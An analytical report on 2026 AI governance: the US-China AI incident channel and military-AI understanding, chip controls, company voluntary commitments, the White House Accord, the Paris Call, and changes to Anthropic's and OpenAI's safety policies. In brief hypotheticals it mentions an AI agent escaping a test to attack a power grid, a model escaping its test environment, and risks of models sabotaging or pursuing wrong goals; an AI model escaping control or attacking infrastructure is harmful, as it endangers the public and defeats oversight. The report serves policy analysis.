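The smaller states in these groups have not withdrawn from wider arrangements, which suggests that the groups are not replacing broad cooperation. At least six Pax Silica countries endorsed the Call for Control, as did the president of the European Commission. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its UN ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue in Geneva. These governments seem to want both secure supplies and a say in global rules.

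The United States seems instead to have replaced the UN's work with a group of its own. It sent an adviser to Geneva but hosted the Pax Silica summit, where it and 34 other nations signed a joint statement on AI growth. China supports both the UN's work and its own organisation, and has to give up little to do so while American opposition keeps any demanding global rule from being considered. If the United States accepted inspections, China would have to decide whether to accept them too.

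Smaller groups can make firmer commitments when members can withhold something valuable from those who break them. Pax Silica might be able to do this for supply chains, since a member that let smugglers through could lose the confidence of its chip suppliers. Its members have not used that leverage to make AI safer. The group's declarations protect technology from outsiders but do not limit which AI models members train or release.

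Pax Silica is currently a firmer arrangement, but it addresses a problem other than safety. Parts of it could later support a safety agreement. A shared record of shipments would help inspectors trace advanced chips, although the record would be incomplete if it left out China. Nothing suggests that the State Department designed it for this purpose.

### What the United States and China have promised each other

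A coalition of other countries cannot replace an understanding between the United States and China, the two governments that control most of the computing power for AI. So far, the two have made only a few brief commitments.

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was shallow, because the American government had already adopted the same principle as policy in 2022, and no leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war. Neither side offered a way to check that the other was complying. The statement may still have had some value, since officials could later build on words that both presidents had accepted.

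President Trump met President Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the first two meetings produced trade agreements, including a tariff truce until 10 January 2027, and a promise to improve communication about AI risks.

#### The incident channel

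The most concrete of these promises is a channel for handling AI incidents. The two governments announced it and a plan to speed up work on military crisis communications on 26 September, after President Xi's three-day visit to Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

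Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and attacks a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and would have to decide quickly whether the American government had ordered it. A trusted channel would let American officials explain what happened and share technical details that might help stop the agent. Both governments would benefit despite their other disagreements, so a promise to maintain such a channel should be one of the easier ones to keep.

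In mid-November, however, the channel was not yet operational. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had planned to use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how each side would warn the other and to exchange methods for testing advanced systems.

That delay alone does not mean the promise has been broken. The United States and the Soviet Union needed ten weeks to set up their hotline after agreeing on it in June 1963, and only seven weeks had passed since the Washington summit. The Board of Trade, which followed from the meeting in May, took longer. China's commerce ministry dates the board's first meeting to 13 November, about six months later, although the White House had said in September that the board was already operating. If the AI channel is still only an announcement in the spring of 2027, the delay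 will compare less favourably with these precedents.

Even with a working line, one side might not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Calls about AI would be most valuable during a crisis, which is when one side might show anger by refusing to talk. Routine exchanges about minor incidents would be better evidence of durability than the announcement was, particularly if they continued through a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

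#### Military decisions

President Trump and President Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length. "SI" in his remarks stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

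The Chinese account is much less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, on what President Xi told his guest.

| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Both presidents agreed | Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together |
| Subject | Military decisions and operations | Security risks associated with AI |
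| Principle | Humans "always" involved; no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI "remains under human control" |
| Term used | Super intelligence | AI |
| Source | AsiaOne | Rediff |

The accounts are compatible, since Chinese officials often publish less detail than American officials and a general commitment to human control could include military operations. But Bessent described a settled agreement, while Xinhua reported a proposal and didn't mention any military promise. If the two sides later disagreed about what the promise meant, China could truthfully say that it had never published the terms Bessent described.

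Bessent's wording also varies. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but probably not the other two. Some warships' last-ditch defences against missiles can already fire without a person approving each shot, so neither navy could easily accept the first version if such systems count as AI.

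Even the narrowest version would demand more of both sides than the nuclear statement does. Leaders rarely face a decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have every reason to keep that decision for themselves. In conventional war, a commander who waits for human approval may lose to an opponent whose machines react faster. Each side would then be tempted to reduce the human role and to suspect that the other had already done so.

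Compliance with the US-China understanding to keep humans in charge of military AI would be almost impossible to observe from outside. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in one minute still counts as involved, and satellite images would not show whether the officer had reviewed the list carefully. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

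Each country's written rules offer a partial check on the promise. President Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If the updated directive required human approval to launch major operations, the promise would at least appear in orders that American officers must follow. A Chinese military regulation to the same effect would be equally useful. Either government could ignore its rules or change them in secret, but a written text would define the commitment better than a television interview does.

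### New chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence is still the H200, which Bessent called Nvidia's second tier. He said that China had ordered few of them while trying to build its own chips, and guessed that China was many years behind.

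He argued that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. In the same interview, he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two positions can coexist. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban while both were building missiles, without having to trust each other's intentions.

Chip controls might help cooperation if they kept China too far behind to gain from cheating secretly. But China has less reason to accept limits that would freeze an American lead, and the controls give it a strong motive to develop suppliers that American officials cannot monitor. Outsiders will find a Chinese company's work harder to trace if it uses Chinese chips at home than if it rents computing power abroad, which leaves records with a foreign operator. The controls may both slow China down and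 make a future agreement harder to verify.

Washington could also offer to relax the restrictions in return for verified restraint. Bessent gave no sign of such an offer, and described President Trump's position on chips as a "very firm line".

The American position on global rules has been just as firm. Two days before the launch of the Call for Control, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and his representatives had already rejected global governance in New Delhi and at the UN. Yet within the same year his government agreed to an incident channel with China and sent Bessent to Macron's meeting. It appears to accept arrangements, such as the incident channel, that leave it free to decide case by case, and to refuse those in which a majority of other countries might tell it what to do. That would rule out an international inspectorate, even if China were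 to accept one.

### Two presidents and a new Congress

President Trump reassured President Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge ..." That assurance covers only the time both men are in power. The American constitution requires Trump to leave office in January 2029, when Xi, who faces no term limit, will be 75.

Good personal relations between the two leaders have practical advantages. Both can overrule ministries that would prefer not to share information, and officials will take an urgent message more seriously if their president has endorsed the channel. The leaders' meetings also set deadlines for staff. But cooperation could end if the two men quarrel or either departs, because no office has a standing duty to continue it. Unlike Soviet and American arms-control inspectors, the officials who handle AI incidents have no agreed text specifying what to report, to whom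 or how fast.

An offended president could let calls go unanswered or cancel the next meeting, and the channel would go dormant without him publicly renouncing it.

American domestic politics may strain the arrangement sooner. Republicans lost the November 2026 midterm elections, and the Straits Times, which published Ng's report, said Democrats had taken control of Congress. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list Washington's changing politics among the threats to better relations with China, along with the chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal.

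The new Congress, which meets in January, cannot easily cancel an understanding it never approved, but it has more power over the bargains that might sustain one. Members of both parties have supported tight limits on chip exports, so Congress could write the restrictions into law and stop the president from relaxing them in exchange for Chinese concessions. It could also strengthen cooperation by funding a permanent office to run the incident channel, or by using a defence bill to require human approval for major military operations. A future president would find these laws much harder to discard than a predecessor's remark to President Xi.

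Losing the midterms also changes what President Trump wants from Beijing. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to show results and build trust through something relatively easy, such as farm trade. Chinese purchases of American crops would help the president in agricultural states where his party did badly. AI and chips are harder, so negotiators who need a quick success may put them off or settle for another general statement.

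The two presidents were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than four weeks before the tariff truce was due to expire. If trade talks failed, either government could suspend AI contacts in retaliation and lose almost nothing by doing so. A more durable arrangement would have to keep working even if the truce ended. It would begin with a joint text, published in both languages, that names the offices at each end of the incident channel and specifies which military decisions require a human.

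## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

AI companies made voluntary promises to President Biden's White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and in the autumn of 2026 to President Trump and at President Macron's meeting in Paris.

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments.

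*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the original wording of the eight commitments. Two researchers separately judged every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, with no explanation of what that involves.

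The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four.

| Commitment | Indicators | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, using staff and outsiders | 3 | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk listed in the commitment |
| Share information about risks | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum for this, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing with government |
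| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | Average of 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average of 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | Average of 92% |
| Report publicly on models and their safety | 7 | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering safety teams |
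| Help with major social problems and public education | 3 | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The paper's results section gives the average for weight security as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit the 17% in its abstract instead. The high average for marking AI-generated content is misleading, because half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. Among the eight that did, the average was still 84%. Many of these companies follow a shared industry standard, and six help run the organization behind it, so they had a clear way to comply.

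Companies also did well on promises that suited their business. Every company kept the part of the reporting commitment that involved describing what its models can do, possibly because such descriptions also advertise the models.

### What public documents can and cannot show

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. A company with excellent security would score zero for protecting its model weights if it never described that security publicly. A company could also receive points for publishing a policy that it doesn't follow.

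This problem is more serious for some commitments than for others. A reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so a zero there is fairly strong evidence that the company offered none. Publishing every detail of how a company secures its model weights could help a thief, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so other companies could probably have said more. Some of those others had little to protect, because they mostly did not develop models themselves.

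The commitments also covered only some models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have released a weaker model without outside testing and still complied. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model at the end of 2024, and some of those models may not have been covered.

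The paper also discusses an earlier review by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six answered. That review found progress on red-teaming, marking content and safety research, but less progress on information sharing and outside reporting. The two reviews broadly agree, though both relied mainly on what companies chose to say.

Neither can show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. OpenAI, for instance, had already hired outsiders to red-team GPT-4 before it signed. To separate the effect of signing from a selection effect, researchers would need the same 30 scores from before July 2023.

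The scores also don't measure how companies behaved after the Biden administration, which had obtained the promises, left office, because they cover only documents published up to three weeks before then. Wang and colleagues published the reasons and references behind every score, so other researchers could repeat the scoring to see whether companies kept their promises afterward.

### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher

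The six highest scores belonged to the six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association of leading AI developers. Members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

These two comparisons involve almost the same companies. The July group consisted of the six companies that founded or later joined the Forum, plus Inflection, which scored 37%. Inflection's low score is only weak evidence that signing early made little difference by itself, because Microsoft hired the company's founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

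Membership may have helped a little. The Forum publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks, and belonging to it was the main way to earn the point for sharing information about risks. But that point adds only 3.3 percentage points to a score, and the gap between the groups was 34 percentage points. Forum members also tend to be large companies with safety researchers, lawyers and many publications, so they would probably have scored well without it. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and comparing their practices before and after they joined would be more informative.

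The Frontier Model Forum can choose whom to admit, and it expects members to develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. But the Forum depends on its members for money and expertise. If it expelled one, it would lose a source of information about some of the most powerful models, and the company could go on selling them.

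Technology companies founded Partnership on AI in 2016, and its partners now include universities, media organisations and civil society groups. It publishes guidance on subjects such as releasing models safely, and companies that support its framework on AI-generated media agree to contribute case studies. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change how member companies behaved, but the companies it had hoped to influence stayed.

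It is unclear whether either body has ever penalised a member for breaking a safety promise. A private warning would leave no public record, so it would do little to deter other members. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness in its early years.

### Seoul and the promise with a deadline

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, each signatory made a publicly checkable promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. By about the time of the summit, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among those that had not.

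Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul promise existed. But Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the first days of February 2025. That cluster is hard to explain without the deadline, so the promise probably affected at least when these companies published. This is better evidence of influence than a single set of compliance scores.

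xAI released only a draft. It said a final version would follow within three months, but did not publish one until August 2025. A critic could count xAI as on time or six months late, depending on whether a draft satisfies the promise.

The frameworks were often thin. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older, safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI's criteria were stricter than the commitments, so a low score does not prove a breach, but it does mean that a company could meet the deadline with a document that an aviation or nuclear regulator would probably reject. The EU's code of practice now calls for more detail from the developers that signed its safety chapter.

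#### Google and the missing safety report

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety testing. Google explained the omission by calling the release experimental, and it published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the British AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

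The Seoul text commits companies to public transparency but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could defend its conduct as compliance. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because customers were using the model before independent researchers could read how Google had tested it, whatever Google called the release. Requiring a report on the day of release would have prevented most of the dispute.

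### The White House Accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq describes it as a single page that sets out four layers of controls and audits. The president called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no government agency supervises it. All the companies that signed, except xAI, had made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had also made those commitments but did not sign the Accord.

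The 2023 commitments had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them. This time there has been some follow-up. The president set up a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed dates for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls four central goals. A Reuters report carried by CNA (2026) gives the details and lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

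| Layer | What the Accord asks for | Milestone agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
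| Board committee | Oversee reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The internal controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into computer systems without permission. The milestones call only for "minimum internal standards" and do not specify them, so two companies could set very different limits on what a model may do and both meet the January date.

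Forming an internal team requires little new work from most signatories. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already have one.

The external audit may be the most demanding part, because someone outside management would examine the company's safeguards. But the Accord sets no requirements for the auditor's qualifications, testing methods or financial independence, and it lets the company keep the results private. Listed companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but laws and professional standards govern their work. AI auditing has few such rules. California recently passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, which could eventually fill part of the gap.

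Companies must also hire auditors by the end of December, a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor could spend January helping to improve the draft standards, or it could accept the job without knowing what it will have to check. The milestones set no deadline for finishing the first audit.

The deadline for the board committee is the least firm, since the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting by then. Suppose an auditor finds, a week before a planned release, that a model escapes from its test environment in one in 50 runs. Under the Accord, the committee is expected to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the company isn't required to delay the release. A committee that approved the release and scheduled the repair for later might still claim to have complied.

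#### What could hold the signatories to it

The task force has some informal influence. Crowell & Moring lists its leaders as the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Companies that sell to the government or fear being investigated by it have reasons to keep these officials satisfied. The Federal Trade Commission also enforces the law against deceptive business claims, so a company that falsely announced an independent audit might face legal trouble even though the Accord is voluntary.

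All this depends on continued interest from the White House. The task force had 120 days from early October to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due at about the same time as the last two milestones. If the officials then turned to other work, the companies would have no further dates to meet. The Accord does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with similar requirements.

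Antitrust law could also weaken the Accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop common safety standards, and competitors that coordinate their conduct risk being sued. Plaintiffs have already brought cases over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that wanted to leave could cite this risk as a respectable reason, even if its real reason was different.

### The Paris Call

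Six weeks after the Accord, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security asked companies for more openness. Seven companies took part in President Macron's meeting on 9 November, but ten signed the text. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the ten as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The six governments and four research and civil society groups, including SaferAI, also signed.

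The most detailed account of the promises is in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers of advanced models agreed to:

- report publicly on their models' abilities, limitations and known risks;
- let qualified independent experts evaluate them;
- set up ways to interrupt a model's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

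The signatories will also publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository and improve how they report serious incidents. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to "establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared technical standards. Much of this still has to be built, and until the signatories agree on a framework, a developer can keep its promise by attending the discussions.

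The promises are also much easier for some signatories to keep than for others. Synthesia makes AI video presenters and Black Forest Labs makes image generators, so neither is likely to have to withdraw a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI have more to lose. They are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the Accord. Rivals such as Google and Meta have promised an audit but have not agreed to publish test results in the Paris repository, so they could gain if a published result put customers off Anthropic or OpenAI.

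Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) thinks the Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also points out that the text sets no shared risk limits, so a company could honestly report a dangerous result and still release the model. CeSIA has particular reason to distrust unenforced promises, having accused Anthropic in *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* of breaking its main safety pledge.

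The criticism is fair, but publishing results could still help. Governments cannot easily set common limits while each developer measures danger in its own way. If companies published comparable results, officials and customers could see which models performed badly, and a regulator with enforcement powers, such as the European Commission, could act on those results. This would work only if companies did not classify every embarrassing result as sensitive.

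### Which promises an outsider could check

Researchers, journalists and rival companies can follow some of these promises without special access. Others would require inspectors, a whistleblower or a cooperative auditor.

| Promise | Source | What an outsider could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by a set date | Seoul | Whether it appeared on time and what it contains | Whether staff follow it |
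| Reward people who report flaws | White House, 2023 | Whether the scheme exists and covers AI models | Whether the company fixes what they find |
| Protect model weights | White House, 2023; Seoul | Published policies, or a theft that becomes public | Whether the protections work |
| Hire an external auditor | Accord | The auditor's name, if the company announces it | How much access the auditor had and what it found |
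| Hold a board committee meeting | Accord | Its members and date, if disclosed | What the committee saw and decided |
| Publish test results | Paris | Which companies contribute to the repository, and how soon after release | Results that companies withhold as sensitive |
| Be able to interrupt a model | Paris | Very little without watching a test | Whether the mechanism would work in an emergency |

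The easiest promises to check mostly involve publishing a document or appointing someone. To learn whether a company's safeguards work, outsiders usually need its cooperation, which it may withhold when it has most to hide. An auditor could reduce the problem by publishing a short statement of which models it tested, how long it had to test them, what access the company refused and whether the models were already on sale. The statement would not reveal how to steal or misuse a model.

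Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part and what they would have done anyway. Reports on the Accord would be due by the end of March 2027, and reports on the Paris Call by early May.

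## Company promises under pressure from competitors and governments

The White House Accord and the Paris Call apply to each company regardless of what its competitors do. Some developers' own safety policies are less firm because they let the company change its safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. Such policies are conditional commitments, meaning promises that lapse or change when a stated condition fails.

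### One testing promise in three forms

Suppose a developer promises to spend two months checking whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could make this promise in three ways:

- Unilateral: it tests for two months whatever anyone else does.
- Conditional on rivals: it tests for two months as long as its competitors do too.
- Mutual: it and its competitors promise each other to test for two months, and agree how to check.

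The condition makes the promise easier to keep because it limits what the developer can lose. If a rival tests for only two weeks and starts taking customers, a developer with a conditional promise can shorten its own tests without breaking its word, while one with a unilateral promise must break its word or accept the losses. The developer's investors also have less reason to oppose making a conditional promise.

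The same condition can make the promise easy to escape. If the developer has five competitors and each is independently 90% likely to test for the full two months, the chance that all five do so is only 59% (0.9⁵), so the condition would fail about two times in five. The developer also has to judge whether its rivals have tested enough, and it gains by deciding that they have not.

Much depends on what a developer has promised to do when nobody knows how its rivals are behaving. It could promise to test unless it has strong evidence that a competitor does not, or to test only if it has strong evidence that all its competitors do. Without strong evidence either way, only the first promise requires testing. In February 2026, Anthropic moved from something like the first promise to something like the second.

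### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to have matching safeguards if a model reached a specified level of capability. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed "ASL-3" protections, which guard against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state groups.

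Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If ASL-3 protections were not ready, executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was theft, delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

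Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how this exception grew. The 2023 text had allowed it only in an "extreme emergency".

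Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. An appendix lists three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
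- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safety and delay its own models if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The list leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, but nothing in the appendix would require Anthropic to delay a model if it happened.

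| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training; withdraw the model or delete its weights if temporary measures fail | No general duty to pause |
| A competitor is careless | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | Anthropic need not follow the stricter industry-wide recommendations |
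| Theft of weights by states | Protection required once AI could dramatically speed up AI development | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show how it has reduced the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals | Threshold removed |
| Public reporting | Summaries of assessments when it deploys a model | Report on overall risk every three to six months |

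The rewrite weakened promises about later models shortly before some of those promises might have applied. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not do an entry-level researcher's job, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

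Crossing that threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had introduced for its relevant models in May 2025, and a written argument about the model's goals. It would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. The next threshold required security against theft by states, which was much more expensive. Anthropic gave up the promise before that requirement applied, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it. It kept the safeguards already in use but weakened its commitment to stronger ones.

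#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic set out its case in a blog post the same day (Anthropic (2026)). It said its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The post cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

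According to the policy, if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the most careless companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

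Any leading developer could use this argument. If each believes it is more careful than the rest, each has a reason to continue, even if all would prefer to stop together. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It changed its promise because of a forecast about its competitors, although its old exception applied only if a rival had passed a threshold or was about to.

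Williams and Freund mention another, more persuasive reason the company gave. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive is strongest when the tests are ambiguous.

#### Whether it broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the comments, one critic recalls more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding the company to a mast. Another says people made career decisions because of the promise to pause. A third points to the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stand to make when the company goes public.

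Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He said his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses and presented such commitments as a route to regulation, not a substitute for it. He added that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

The written policy gives both sides some support. Anthropic had stated that its executives and board could change the policy, and it followed that procedure. But the old exception described when the company might lower its safeguards, and a reader could reasonably infer that it would not do so otherwise. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the exception, so it never had to show that a rival met the exception's condition. One LessWrong critic argues more broadly that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. This argument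 would apply equally to version 3.0.

Williams and Freund were initially quite negative about the change but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not keep. They value the new risk reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. Their main worries are that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra transparency, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but he also considers breaking them openly more honest than breaking them silently later.

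Openness about the change makes it easier to judge but does not make the next promise more durable. Williams and Freund suggest some unilateral promises that would burden a company little and might last, such as minimum staffing for safety work and a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. An outsider could check both more easily than a general promise to contain catastrophic risk.

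#### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy again twice in April 2026, then in May and July. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on policy changes, to request independent reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

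The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, is more mixed. The company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its competitor promises do not cover. But it also reduced the group that must see a complete risk report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. The others receive a version with minimal redactions.

Version 3.4 also clarifies when AI has automated research enough to count as "highly capable". Anthropic will not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, so that the overall pace of progress stays constant. Both of the competitor promises that can require a delay apply only to highly capable models, so a threshold that is harder to cross postpones the point at which either promise could bind the company.

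### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and updated it in April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including "High" and "Critical", that trigger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to do the following:

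- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

Like Anthropic's old footnote, the clause makes the stricter safeguards depend on competitors' conduct. It is firmer in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a system, which outsiders can see. The footnote let Anthropic loosen its safeguards when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold.

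But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the condition about overall risk offers little protection if several companies use the same reasoning. Each could correctly find that its own adjustment adds only slightly to the danger others have already created, but after five companies had done so, the total danger might be much larger.

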